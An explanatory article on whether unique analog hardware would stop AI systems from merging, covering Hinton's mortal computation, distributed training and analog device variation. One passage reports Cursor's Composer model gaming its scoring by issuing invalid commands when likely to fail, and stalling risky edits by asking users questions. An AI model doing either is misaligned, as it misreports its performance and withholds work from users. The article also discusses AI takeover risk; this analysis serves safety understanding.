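# Can Unique, Uncopyable Hardware Keep AI Systems from Merging into One Intelligence?

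## What is the argument that unique hardware would keep AI systems separate?

Most AI systems today are neural networks that run on digital chips, and anyone with a system's files can copy it exactly. A company can run thousands of copies at once, let each learn from different material, and combine what they have learned into one improved model. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a Nobel laureate in physics, thinks this ability is a large part of why digital AI may overtake human intelligence. Brains lack this ability, and so would computers with analog components, which differ slightly from chip to chip, if their learned knowledge worked only on the chip that acquired it. The safety argument is that AI systems on such hardware might remain separate individuals, whereas digital systems could merge into a hive intelligence, meaning many AI systems that work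 as one by pooling what they learn, coordinating what they do, or adopting one set of goals.

### Weights, training and copies

A neural network uses a long series of multiplications and additions to turn an input, such as text, into an output, such as a guess at the next word. In an artificial neuron with two inputs x₁ and x₂, the output depends on the sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The weights w₁ and w₂ determine how much each input counts. Large models have billions of weights.

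Training adjusts a network's weights in repeated steps. At each step, a program runs the network on some data, measures the error in its output and computes the gradient, which is the list of small weight changes that would most reduce that error. The program applies a fraction of those changes and repeats the process with new data. The standard way to compute the gradient is backpropagation, which works backward through the network's layers from the error at the output. In the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* in June 2025, Hinton discussed a very small language model from 1985 that learned this way from its errors in predicting the next word. It stored no sentences, yet it could complete sentences it had never seen. All its knowledge was in its weights, as is true of the large models descended from it, so copying the weights copies the knowledge.

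An instance is one running copy of a model. Two instances on different digital machines behave alike partly because a digital circuit treats every voltage within one band as a 1 and every voltage within another as a 0, so small differences between transistors don't affect the result. *On the possibility of deep alignment* (Kiefer, 2025) describes this layer of encoding as a hard filter on the machine's microscopic states. The instances also behave alike because their machines share a specification. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (Kleiner, 2024) traces the separation of software from hardware to the instruction set architecture, which specifies every operation a processor can carry out. Chips of different size, speed and internal design can implement the same instruction set, and programs refer only to that set. A weight of 0.5 therefore means the same thing on every machine that runs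 the program. This makes weight sharing possible, in which one instance passes its weights, or changes to them, directly to another.

### Computing with physical quantities

Analog hardware computes with continuous physical quantities, such as voltage and conductance (the ease with which a component passes current), instead of bits. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez et al., 2026) illustrates the difference with the equation for steady decay, in which a quantity x shrinks at a rate proportional to its size. A digital program solves the equation with a loop that repeatedly multiplies x by a constant and subtracts a hundredth of the result from x. An analog computer solves it with a circuit in which the output voltage of a component called an integrator represents x. A wire carries that voltage through a multiplier back to the integrator's input, which makes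 the voltage decay as the equation prescribes, and the user measures it. The circuit executes no instructions. It is a physical model of the problem, so the quality of its parts limits the accuracy of the answer.

A common analog design for neural networks is a grid of wires with a memory device at every crossing. Each device stores one weight as its conductance. Inputs arrive as voltages along the rows, and each device passes a current equal to voltage times conductance. The currents add up along the columns, so the grid performs all its multiplications and additions at once. The attraction is lower energy use, because the weights stay where the computing happens, while a conventional digital chip has to move them between memory and processor.

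A drawback of analog hardware is device variation, the physical differences between components made to the same design. If one device on chip A passes 4 per cent more current than it should, training can compensate without identifying the flaw, by settling on a setting about 4 per cent lower. If that setting is then copied to chip B, where the corresponding device passes 3 per cent too little current, the result is about 7 per cent too low, and millions of other devices on chip B have errors of their own. For reasons like this, Ulmann and colleagues write, engineers cannot train a network once and copy its weights from one piece of analog hardware to the next. They must train the model, "or at least fine-tune" it (train it further from weights it already has), on the system that will run it. Even then, the weights may drift during operation, and the system will need recalibration or retraining.

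### Immortal and mortal computation

Hinton calls digital computation immortal and the analog alternative mortal. He contrasted the two in a Cambridge lecture, "Two Paths to Intelligence", on 25 May 2023. Its abstract appears in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023). His abstract for an MIT lecture, *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, gives a fuller version. He reused that title for the University of Oxford's *Romanes Lecture* in February 2024 and again in Bristol.

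He starts from the purpose of digital computers, which was to let a person tell a machine exactly what to do. That purpose justified high energy use and precise fabrication, which let the same program run on physically different machines. A computer that learns does not need exact instructions, so its designers could give up the separation of software from hardware and use very low-power analog circuits. A learning algorithm would then have to exploit the peculiarities of each chip without a good model of them. In this approach, called mortal computation, the knowledge works only on the hardware that learned it and is lost when that hardware fails.

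Learning algorithms of roughly this kind exist. Backpropagation suits analog hardware badly, because mismatches between devices introduce errors into the gradient. Ulmann and colleagues describe two alternatives, equilibrium propagation and coupled learning, that avoid this problem by running the same circuit twice. In the first run, the circuit settles into a state of minimum energy with its outputs free. In the second, the training procedure pushes the outputs slightly toward the correct answer and lets the circuit settle again. Each weight then changes according to how much the squared voltage across its own device differed between the two runs. The measurement already includes the effects of any departure from the device's design, so nobody needs to know what those departures are. *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) concludes that such algorithms can work around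 a chip's irregularities, and that the resulting network is tied to that chip in a way that no purely digital program is.

Ulmann and colleagues use "mortal" in a weaker sense, for networks that engineers train in software and then transfer to analog chips. A digital master copy survives if a chip fails, and each new chip needs only an adjustment. In Hinton's stronger case, the machine learns on its own hardware and no master copy exists. The safety argument depends on the stronger case, or something close to it.

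A mortal machine can still pass on what it knows by teaching. A younger analog computer learns to mimic the outputs of an older one, a technique machine-learning researchers call distillation. The student develops weights that suit its own hardware and give similar answers, though Hinton remarks that "education is a slow and painful process". Digital copies can share what they learn faster, because thousands of identical agents can study thousands of different datasets and average their weight changes. Hinton says this is why chatbots such as GPT-4 and Gemini can learn thousands of times more than any one person. In the Bristol abstract, he says digital systems are millions of times more efficient than people at sharing information.

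In the Cambridge abstract, Hinton concludes that large-scale digital computation is probably far better than biological computation at acquiring knowledge and may soon be much more intelligent than people. In the MIT abstract, he warns that people would be unlikely to stop a digital superintelligence if it ever wanted to take control, so the most urgent research question is how to ensure that it never wants to. In Bristol, he called it "incredibly risky" to develop such systems for short-term profit.

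None of these abstracts recommends analog hardware as a safety measure. They describe mortal computation as a low-power alternative that would probably learn less well. Hinton even suggests that digital intelligences should be less susceptible to religion and wars because they are immortal and did not evolve. On that view, mortality would be a disadvantage in an AI system. The idea that unique hardware would protect people from a merged superintelligence is an inference from Hinton's premises and does not carry his authority.

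### An attempt at a formal definition

Kleiner tries to make the distinction between mortal and immortal computation exact in order to argue that if consciousness is a computation, it must be a mortal one. This purpose is unrelated to merging. A computation is immortal if and only if there is a class of reference computations, c_ref, such that the computation consists of members of that class, run in some order and combined with one another. All other computations are mortal. The model for c_ref is the instruction set of a processor. Any system that can carry out an immortal computation must therefore also be able to carry out the reference computations from which it is built.

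Read literally, the definition is too broad, because it allows a computation to serve as its own reference class, which would make every computation immortal. The needed restriction comes from a condition Kleiner states in the surrounding prose, that a whole class of hardware implements the reference computations. This condition matters for merging because knowledge can move freely between machines when they all meet a common specification and the knowledge refers only to that specification. Analog chips that have learned in place meet no common specification precise enough to allow this transfer.

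Kleiner also distinguishes two readings of "mortal", which have different consequences for safety. On the epistemic reading, a mortal computation is an ordinary computation that an outside programmer does not fully know. On the ontic reading, it escapes some of the limits of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a digital computer. If the epistemic reading is right, the obstacle to copying is ignorance, and enough measurement could remove it. An engineer who knew every quirk of chips A and B could calculate the settings that make B behave like A.

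The mathematics favours the epistemic reading, at least for practical purposes. Ulmann and colleagues review proofs that analog computers compute exactly the functions that Turing machines compute, once their results have to withstand arbitrarily small disturbances. Kleiner would answer that two different computations can produce the same function. That is true and may well matter for consciousness, but it matters much less for copying, because a machine that gives the same outputs as another can do the same work. The barrier to copying analog hardware is therefore the amount of measuring, calculating or retraining needed to move knowledge from one chip to another. That amount is a matter of degree, whereas Kleiner's definition sorts computations into two categories.

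### The premises

As a set of numbered premises, the safety argument reads:

1. Each analog machine is physically unique.
2. Weights fitted to one analog machine do not work on another.
3. So analog machines cannot pool their learning quickly.
4. So no hive intelligence forms among them.

Hardly anyone disputes that chips differ, but premise 2 depends on how large the differences are and what effect they have. To test it, we need to know why a network trained on one analog chip fails on another, and whether engineers can make one set of weights work on many differing chips. The phrase "or at least fine-tune" hints at a weaker premise, that copied weights fit the new chip poorly but still save most of the training. Premise 2 also has to cover changes to weights, because digital copies in Hinton's account average their changes. Two analog chips with somewhat different weights might still both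 benefit from the same small adjustment. If so, analog machines could pool some of their learning without exchanging complete sets of weights.

Premise 3 follows from premise 2 only if weight sharing is the one fast channel between machines. Judging that requires knowing how digital copies pool what they learn, which sets the standard of comparison, and how much machines can teach each other through outputs alone. In *Hinton*, the gears to ascension (2023), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, doubts that the other channels would stay slow. The writer expects that engineers could scan an analog chip with laboratory equipment, use a trained AI to convert the scan into settings for a different chip, and then use distillation to correct errors in the conversion. The writer thinks the copy would be inexact but that this would hardly matter. This is conjecture without experimental support,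 but it is relevant because the argument requires every route between chips to be slow, including combinations of routes.

The step to premise 4 depends on the argument's biggest unstated assumption, that AI systems must pool their learning before they can become one. Testing this assumption means asking whether systems that cannot share weights would still act as one.

Even if all four premises hold, the argument has practical value only if two more conditions are met. First, advanced AI would have to move to hardware that resists copying, or makers of digital chips would have to build similar resistance into their products. Second, uncopyable AI would have to be safer on balance. Separateness does not guarantee this, because a single analog machine could be dangerous by itself.

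### Three things that merging can mean

"Merging" runs together three things that can occur separately: pooled learning, coordinated action and a single set of goals.

Hinton's contrast concerns pooled learning, in which the other systems soon know what one system finds out. The argument from unique hardware applies directly to pooled learning, but only among copies of exactly the same network, because the sharing Hinton describes works by averaging their weights. Models with different designs have no matching weights to average. Unique hardware would therefore prevent pooled learning only within a family of copies, though such a family can be very large today.

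Coordinated action means that systems divide up work, keep each other informed and carry out a joint plan. This requires communication but not access to one another's weights. Human brains are mortal computers in Hinton's sense, and nobody can copy what one brain has learned into another, yet people run armies, churches and companies. Hinton's MIT abstract mentions religion and wars, both of which are things that mortal computers do together in large numbers. It is less clear how well artificial mortal computers would coordinate. *Mortal Computation* (2023), a long theoretical paper, lists among its open questions what kinds of cognition emerge when groups of mortal computing systems cooperate or compete. Premises 1 to 3 do not settle this, since they concern what the systems can learn from one another and how fast.

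AI systems have a single set of goals if they all pursue the same ends, which they can do without any contact. Two analog chips that train on the same examples, toward the same measure of success, may well come to favour the same outcomes even though none of their weights match. Distillation could also spread goals, since a student that imitates a teacher's outputs imitates the choices in them. Identical weights do not guarantee common goals in use, since two instances of one digital chatbot can be instructed to bargain for opposite sides in a negotiation.

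Kiefer separately connects mortal computation with goals, arguing that real desires and values require a system whose physical fluctuations drive its thinking. Digital machines suppress these fluctuations by design. Kiefer welcomes the implication that machines able to grow without limit through easy, lossless knowledge sharing are not capable of sophisticated agency. The argument depends on a contested theory of life and motivation, and it addresses whether a machine can want anything at all, not whether many machines would want the same thing. Kiefer also concedes that truly motivated AI would raise a different worry, about self-interested agents. If the theory is right, moving to analog hardware would reduce the pooling of knowledge but also create machines with their own goals, which might conflict or coincide.

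The gears to ascension suggests that separate physical systems would operate as one conscious entity if distillation linked them tightly enough while they learned. This possibility also makes the three meanings harder to separate. Nobody has shown that it would happen, but it does not require the systems to share any weights, so unique hardware alone would not rule it out.

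## How do digital copies pool what they learn?

Copies of a large model already pool what they learn during training. The work is too big for one machine, so developers spread it over many copies of the same network, which combine their weight changes after every step, as Hinton describes.

### Gradient averaging

Suppose M copies of a network start with the same weights, w. Each copy reads a different batch of data and computes its own gradient, which gives g₁, g₂ and so on up to g_M. The machines exchange these gradients, average them and apply the result:

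w_new = w + η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_M) / M

The learning rate, η, is the small fraction of the proposed change that the program applies. (Most textbooks define the gradient with the opposite sign and therefore subtract it.) Suppose a weight is 0.50 on two copies and η is 0.1. The first copy computes a change of +0.3 from its data, and the second computes a change of −0.1 from its own. The average is +0.1, so both copies add 0.01 and the weight becomes 0.51. Because the copies matched before the step and made the same change, they still match and can repeat the procedure throughout training. Each copy's weights now also reflect data that only the other copy read.

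If the batches are of equal size, the averaged gradient is the same as the one a single machine would have computed from all the data together. A thousand copies can therefore process a thousand batches in the time one copy needs for one. Together they take only one step in that time, but it is more accurate because random differences between batches partly cancel out. Averaging over M copies shrinks the random error in the gradient by a factor of √M, so an estimate from 100 copies has a tenth of the random error of one copy's. Once the estimate is accurate enough, further copies add little.

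The method also requires a lot of communication, because the copies must exchange a number for every weight at every step. One slow machine delays all the others, and a failure can force the whole system to repeat a step (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*).

### Why the copies must match

Averaging makes sense only if each weight does the same job in every copy. A very small network shows what happens when it doesn't. The network has one input, x, and two hidden units, which are artificial neurons between the input and the output. Each unit multiplies x by its input weight and passes on the result if it is positive, or 0 otherwise. The network's output is the sum of the two units' outputs.

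In network A, the first unit has an input weight of 1 and the second has −1. The first responds to positive inputs and the second to negative ones, so the output is the absolute value of the input x. Network B has the same two units in the opposite order and computes the same function.

| Network | First unit's input weight | Second unit's input weight | Output for x = 3 | Output for x = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
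| A | 1 | −1 | 3 | 3 |
| B | −1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Average of A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average of two perfect networks outputs 0 for everything.

Sharing changes to the weights fails in the same way. Suppose A learns from new data to raise its output for positive inputs by 10 per cent, and does so by increasing its first unit's input weight from 1 to 1.1. If B adds the same 0.1 to its own first unit's input weight, that weight goes from −1 to −0.9. B's output for negative inputs then falls by 10 per cent, while its output for positive inputs, which should have risen, doesn't change.

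Here an engineer could fix the mismatch by swapping B's units back. But a layer of 1,000 units has 1,000! possible orders, a number with 2,568 digits. Two networks that start from different random weights will also divide the work among their units differently, so there may be no order that lines them up exactly. Digital copies avoid the problem because they start from the same file. Two networks that learned separately have no such shared starting point, even if they run on identical digital chips. Some of what keeps analog machines apart would therefore come from their separate histories rather than their hardware.

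### How long it takes to copy a trillion weights

A model with a trillion one-byte weights contains 8 trillion bits. A network link that carries 400 gigabits per second, a common speed for AI chips in data centers, would transfer the model in 20 seconds. Large models are spread over many chips, each with its own link, and 32 links working in parallel would cut the time to about 0.6 seconds.

Measurements from reinforcement learning come close to this. In this training, a model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Developers usually run the attempts on one set of chips and the training on another, so they have to copy the new weights across after each step. Licker, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *fabric-lib*, sent the trillion weights of the model Kimi K2 from 256 training chips to 128 others in 1.2 seconds. Earlier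 systems took between 10 and 100 seconds for models of similar size, largely because they first gathered all the weights at one chip, whose link became a bottleneck. In the new system, every training chip sends its share directly to the chips that need it.

The network now accounts for little of the delay. One chip that Licker and colleagues timed spent 518 milliseconds reassembling weights that had been split across the training chips, 357 milliseconds waiting for other chips, and only about 42 milliseconds on transfers and other work that did not overlap with the rest. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a smaller system, which sends 260 gigabytes of weights to six running copies of a Qwen model. Transferring the data alone would take about 0.7 seconds per receiving machine, but an update takes 15 to 18 seconds because the software also has to gather, convert and load the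 weights.

*WeightBridge* (Jiang, Hsia and colleagues, 2026) explains why so much conversion is necessary. Programs for training and programs for running a model divide the same weights among chips in different ways, and may also reorder, pack or round them. The receiving chips therefore store the numbers in different places from the sending chips. This resembles the swapped units, except that the software can work out exactly where each number belongs. Using this mapping, Jiang and colleagues moved a trillion-weight model, this time at two bytes per weight, in about twice the shortest time the network allowed.

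Transferring weights still takes time. In one production system that Jiang and colleagues observed, chips stood idle for up to 27 per cent of the time while they waited for weights. But these systems update after every training step, and the delays that concern their engineers last seconds. An analog machine that had to learn the same material by studying another machine's answers would need to be extremely fast to compete.

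In these systems, the running copies send transcripts of their attempts to the training chips, which compute the weight changes centrally. The developer of a digital system trains once and copies the result to every instance. Analog machines could exchange transcripts too, but each would have to repeat the training for itself.

### Distant sites and mixed chips

Averaging at every step suits machines in one building, with fast links between them. Google researchers developed a method called DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, for machines that are far apart. Each site, which they call a learner, trains its own copy for H steps without contacting the others. The system then calculates how far each copy has moved from the common starting point, averages those movements and uses the average to update the shared weights:

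Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ_start − θ_m)

Here θ_start is the weights that all M learners began with, and θ_m is learner m's weights after H steps. The system treats Δ as a gradient, so it moves the shared weights in the opposite direction to Δ. It also adds momentum, which carries part of the previous updates into each new one and gives a much better model than plain averaging of the weights. Communicating once every H steps cuts the total traffic by a factor of H.

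Decoupled DiLoCo, the 2026 version, also removes the need for learners to keep pace with one another. It divides the weights into 24 fragments and synchronizes one at each step, so every weight gets an update once every 24 steps. A central program collects a fragment from whichever learners are ready, gives more influence to those that have processed more data, and sends back the result. A learner that breaks down misses some updates and catches up later.

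The method loses little quality. Douillard (2026), in the announcement *Decoupled DiLoCo*, reports an average benchmark score of 64.1 per cent, against 64.4 per cent for conventional training. In simulations with eight data centers, the method cut the required bandwidth from 198 gigabits per second to 0.84. The team also trained a 12-billion-weight model across four US regions over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, more than 20 times faster than it could have with conventional synchronization. At 5 gigabits per second, a trillion one-byte weights would take about 27 minutes to transfer.

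The researchers tested what happens when extra machines become available partway through a run. They trained a model with 2 billion weights on four learners and at times raised the number to 16. Each new learner copied the current state from one already running, so it acquired everything the group had learned in the time it took to receive a file. With total computation held constant, the largest expansion cut training time to 62 per cent of the original and left the average score on text tasks almost unchanged, at 60.7 against 60.6.

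Another experiment used two generations of Google's TPU chips in the same run, with four learners on each. The slowest learners were 18 per cent behind the fastest, and the researchers added random variation in speed. When the system waited for all eight learners before each update, the model averaged 54.4 on text tasks and 37.6 on image tasks. When it updated as soon as any one learner was ready, the scores dropped to 51.4 and 25.7. Adding a short grace period to let more learners contribute to each update raised them to 55.3 and 37.0, with no chips idle.

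The difficulty in that experiment was timing. Each weight meant the same thing on the older and newer chips, and the central program regularly overwrote every learner's weights with common values, so any small differences in how the chips rounded their results had little chance to build up. According to Douillard, mixed runs matched the quality of runs on one type of chip. The test was limited, because one company designed both generations and the largest models in the paper's comparisons with conventional training had 9 billion weights. Still, it is good evidence that physical differences between digital chips don't seriously hinder pooling.

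DiLoCo also shows that copies can pool their learning without matching exactly at every moment. The learners' weights drift apart between updates, but the average of their changes is still useful. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, a successor from 2026, lets the learners reach only approximate agreement by mixing their weights gradually. On models of up to a billion weights, it used the available computing power better than DiLoCo did, with comparable or nearly the same training progress. This tolerance for differences doesn't necessarily extend to analog machines. DiLoCo's learners start from the same weights and drift a short way because they read different data, whereas the same stored setting has different effects on different analog chips from the outset.

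### Copies that stay apart too long

Drift does eventually become a problem. In *Collective Model Intelligence Requires Compatible Specialization*, Pari, Jelassi and Agrawal (2024) fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on mathematics and another on computer code. At intervals, they combined the two copies and tested the result on problems that required both skills. The combined model improved at first, but after a certain point it got worse, even though each specialist was still improving in its own subject.

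Pari and colleagues attribute the decline to differences in how the two copies represented information. The copies' internal activity on the same text grew less similar as training went on. Mixing some general text into the specialist training did not improve the merged model. Merging worked better when a small trainable component set how much to rely on each specialist for each piece of text, but the gains leveled off when the researchers gave that component more layers to choose from. They conclude that specialized models should exchange information in a well-defined common format, as people do with language, rather than by blending their internal activity.

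The curve that rises and then falls comes from running both specialists side by side and averaging the outputs of corresponding layers, so it does not directly measure the effect of averaging their weights. The experiment also changed only some layers of a small model, and larger models might tolerate a longer separation. But the result fits the two-unit example, in which a shared number is useless once it means different things in different networks.

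A developer of digital models can get around this in two ways. The copies can synchronize often, every few dozen steps in DiLoCo, so that their weights never drift far apart. Or the developer can collect the data that the specialists learned from and train a single model on all of it. Thousands of copies that had learned independently for months would be much harder to merge, which limits how well agents could go out into the world, learn different things and later combine their weights.

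### Do deployed models learn from use?

Most models that people use do not change their weights as they work. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that developers adjust a frontier model's weights in large batches before release and then freeze them, so telling a chatbot that it did a good job has no effect on its weights. Freezing them makes sense because hostile users could teach a constantly updating model to be racist, and well-meaning users might cause it to forget what it learned in training. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) also describes current models as static once deployed and gaining nothing from interactions with users.

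Cursor, a company that makes software for programmers, is an exception. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company retrains its coding model, Composer, on customers' responses to it. Each cycle starts with billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from interactions with the current version. Software converts customers' reactions, such as whether they keep the model's edits, into scores, and the training system adjusts all the model's weights based on those scores. If the new version passes a set of tests, Cursor releases it. The cycle takes about five hours, so customers can receive several new versions in a day.

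This is close to Hinton's picture of many instances that all benefit from what each of them encounters, although a central system does the learning. It also shows that instances can share bad habits. At one stage, the training system threw out any example in which Composer had issued an invalid command to another program. Composer learned to issue invalid commands when it was likely to fail at a task, because this avoided a low score. At another stage, it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, since it lost no points for code it had not written. Cursor noticed both problems and changed the scoring. If it had missed them, every customer would have received a model with the same faults.

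Such faults are hard to remove. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compares learning in the weights with a system that leaves the weights unchanged and looks up documents. Someone can delete a harmful document, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights.

Many systems therefore keep what they learn outside the weights. *Learning on the Job* (2026) studies agents that learn from feedback on their work while their weights stay frozen. Written lessons can go to any machine that can read them, even one that shares no weights with the machine that wrote them. *Are we in a continual learning overhang*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that methods for continually updating weights may be closer than most people think, and warns that much safety research assumes frozen weights.

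Cursor's plans could partly reduce this pooling, because Jackson and colleagues are exploring versions of Composer for particular organizations and types of work. Customers might well get better models that way, but if the versions trained separately for long enough, they could become incompatible in the way Pari and colleagues found.

### How much does each copy learn from experience?

Ferenc Huszár, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Cambridge, raised a different objection to Hinton's argument in a 2023 essay. He argued that the benefit of pooling is limited by how much each copy learns from each experience. If a copy learns very little from a conversation, it has very little to share, however quickly it can share it.

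As a rough formula, if N copies each have an amount of experience d and learn an amount r per unit of experience, the group learns at most N × r × d. It usually learns less because many copies have similar experiences. *The next paradigm*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, estimates that r for current models in training is about a millionth of what it is for humans. On that estimate, a group would need at least a million copies, each with as much experience as one person, to learn as much as that person.

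Composer's results are consistent with this. Each of its cycles uses several billion tokens, and a person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about 17 years to read one billion. Jackson and colleagues report that in a comparison between versions, the share of edits that customers kept rose by 2.28 per cent and the number of dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 per cent. These improvements may have taken more than one cycle. They say that the signal from customers is noisy and that progress requires large batches. This is expected from the arithmetic of gradient averaging, because much of the benefit of extra copies is that they cancel noise.

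Huszár's objection still applies where learning changes the weights. It does not refute Hinton, because digital systems can make up for a low r with a very large N. A popular model has far more conversations in a day than any person has in a lifetime, and a company can train one set of weights on them. Pooling helps most with knowledge spread thinly over many cases, such as which kinds of edits programmers tend to undo. It helps much less where a person could learn the same thing from one good example.

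The comparison looks different for learning within a single session. A model can pick up a new task from a few examples or a page of instructions without any change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. *The next paradigm* presents the argument that this ability is improving so fast that models may never need to update their weights from use. If that is right, the most efficient learning in AI systems already happens in a form that copies cannot share by averaging their weights, because it depends on the text in front of the model. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* proposes moving such lessons into the weights by extracting them from the records of a model's work, training the model on them and deploying it again. Without such a step, copies have to pass the lessons on as text. Analog machines could also pass on lessons as text, so uncopyable hardware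 would do less to keep them from pooling what they learn.

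## Why does a network trained on one analog chip fail on another?

Digital copies can pool their weights because a stored number has the same effect on every machine that runs the program. On an analog chip, the effect of a stored setting depends on the component that holds it, and no two components are exactly alike. How much these differences harm performance depends on the network, the hardware, and whether the weights came from a digital computer or from learning on the chip.

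### How a crossbar multiplies and adds

Engineers call the grid of wires that stores weights as conductances a crossbar. The device at each crossing acts as an adjustable resistor. Suppose two rows carry 0.2 and 0.1 volts, and the resistors joining them to one column have conductances of 10 and 30 microsiemens. By Ohm's law, current equals voltage times conductance, so the resistors pass 2 and 3 microamperes. By Kirchhoff's current law, currents that meet in a wire add up, so 5 microamperes flow out of the column. In general, the current from column j is

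I_j = Σ V_i × G_ij

where V_i is the voltage on row i, G_ij is the conductance where row i crosses column j, and the sum runs over all the rows.

Because a conductance can't be negative, a single device can't store a negative weight. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Bulk-Switching Memristor-based Compute-In-Memory Module for Deep Neural Network Training*, therefore store each weight in a pair of devices on neighboring columns and subtract one column's current from the other's. Their chip has four crossbars, each with 64 rows and 64 columns. The devices are memristors, whose conductance changes when a voltage pulse rearranges defects inside them and then roughly holds its new value. Converters turn digital inputs into voltages, and column currents back into digital numbers. Some photonic chips do the same arithmetic with light, by controlling how much of each beam reaches a detector.

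### Variation, writing errors, drift and noise

The devices on an analog chip vary from the day it leaves the factory. Two memristors can respond differently to the same pulse, and the amplifiers and wires around them differ too. Some devices don't adjust at all. In simulations of titanium-dioxide crossbars, *Hardware-aware Training Techniques for Improving Robustness of Ex-Situ Neural Network Transfer* (2023) assumed that an average of about 3 per cent of the first layer's weights were stored on devices stuck at high or low resistance.

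Writing a weight adds another error. To set a memristor, Wu and colleagues' system resets it to its lowest conductance, sends increasingly strong pulses and reads the device after each one. If the conductance overshoots the target, the system sends pulses that push it back. *Hardware-Aware Model Design and Training of Silicon-based Analog Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the conductance can be set no more accurately than it can be read, and interference from other parts of the circuit can distort the reading.

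Stored values also drift. *Guidance and Control Neural Network Acceleration using Memristors* (2025) reports that after 24 hours a network's error was 1.4 to 1.6 times as large with phase-change memory, which stores a value in the structure of a material, and about 1.3 times as large with resistive memory. Wu and colleagues' memristors held 16 separate levels well for the same length of time. Temperature can matter more than time. In *Perfecting Imperfect Physical Neural Networks with Transferable Robustness using Sharpness-Aware Training* (2024), Xu, Luo and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a 0.2 °C change cut a photonic network's accuracy from a theoretical 99 per cent to 67 per cent.

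Noise is random fluctuation from one moment to the next. Semenova, Porte and colleagues (2019) found in *Fundamental aspects of noise in analog-hardware neural networks* that its effect depends heavily on whether neurons share it. If 200 neurons each have independent noise of 10 per cent, the noise in their average is about 0.7 per cent. But averaging doesn't reduce the noise from a flickering laser or an unsteady power supply, because it disturbs all 200 neurons in the same way.

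Fixed differences between two chips' components make one chip's settings wrong for the other from the start. Noise limits a chip's accuracy but doesn't make it unique, and drift makes a chip differ from its own earlier state.

### A subtraction on two chips

Suppose a chip should output x₁ − x₂. Each of its two components multiplies an input by a stored setting and by the component's own gain, which should be 1. On chip A the gains are 1.1 and 0.9. Training on this chip produces settings of 1/1.1 ≈ 0.909 and −1/0.9 ≈ −1.111, which cancel the gain errors exactly.

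On chip B the gains are 0.9 and 1.1. With A's settings, B outputs 0.818x₁ − 1.222x₂. For the input (1, 1), this gives −0.40 instead of the correct answer, 0. The table compares three pairs of settings on the same input.

| Settings | Output of chip A | Output of chip B |
|---|---|---|
| Designed for a perfect chip: 1 and −1 | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| Learned on chip A: 0.909 and −1.111 | 0 | −0.40 |
| Learned on chip B: 1.111 and −0.909 | 0.40 | 0 |

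Settings learned on chip A produce twice as much error on chip B as settings that ignore both chips' flaws, because the corrections for A's flaws add to the error from B's own. This doubling is a worst case, since the two chips' flaws are exactly opposite. If gains vary at random with a small standard deviation σ, a weight designed for a perfect chip is off by about σ on a real one, while a weight learned on another chip is off by about √2 × σ, or 1.4 times as much.

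The damage also depends on the input. For (1, 0), chip B outputs 0.82 instead of 1, so a classifier that only checks whether the output is positive would still be right. Errors do the most harm when the correct answer is a small difference between large quantities.

Changes to the settings transfer better than the settings themselves. Suppose each chip has learned the subtraction on its own hardware, and new data show that the output should be 1.1x₁ − x₂. Chip A raises its first setting by 0.091. If chip B adds the same 0.091 to its own first setting, its response to x₁ grows by 0.082, which is 82 per cent of the required change. The chips could therefore share this change fairly well, even though exchanging complete settings would make both less accurate. Sharing changes works only if matching components do the same job on both chips, which is unlikely if the two networks began from different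 random weights. Experiments would have to show whether it also works for deep networks with millions of devices.

### Accuracy losses without correction

Xu and colleagues tested the effect using four of the 16 microrings on a photonic chip. Microrings are tiny loops, and the amount of light they pass changes as a heater warms them. The researchers measured how one ring responded to current, assumed that the others behaved identically, and trained a network in software to recognize handwritten digits. When they applied the resulting currents to the real chip, accuracy fell from a theoretical 98 per cent to 80 per cent. When they varied the temperature between 21 and 23 °C, it fell as low as 7 per cent, below the 10 per cent expected from guessing.

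They also simulated a larger photonic circuit, a 64-by-64 mesh of interferometers, as the last stage of an otherwise digital network for the same task. Settings computed for a perfect mesh gave 97.4 per cent accuracy without manufacturing errors and 69.1 per cent with them. Training the network with the flawed mesh included raised accuracy on that mesh to 92.3 per cent. But when the researchers moved those settings to other simulated meshes, with different random errors of the same size, accuracy fell to 58.6 per cent.

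So the settings fitted to one flawed chip did worse elsewhere than settings fitted to no particular chip, as in the subtraction example. The corrections for the original chip may not be the whole reason, because the network trained in the loop was also nearly twice as sensitive to small changes in its settings, by Xu and colleagues' measure.

In *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (2026), unmodified large language models with about 1 billion to 14 billion weights scored close to chance on multiple-choice tests in most settings one day after being programmed on phase-change and resistive memory. Very small networks can be unreliable too. In the titanium-dioxide simulations, a network with eight hidden neurons classified only 18.5 per cent of the test examples correctly in at least 95 per cent of its simulated transfers.

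Some networks lose little accuracy when they move between chips. *An Energy-Efficient Adiabatic Capacitive Neural Network Chip* (2025) describes tests on five randomly chosen chips that compute with capacitors. The chips made only a few more errors than the software version, and the number of errors varied slightly from chip to chip. In *Contrastive local learning in large nonlinear analog circuits*, Pandey, Wu and colleagues (2026) simulated a circuit of 1,247 transistors that classifies digits in 8-by-8-pixel images. They trained it without device variation, then added it. Accuracy barely changed until the variation was more than ten times the level they took from a real transistor's specifications.

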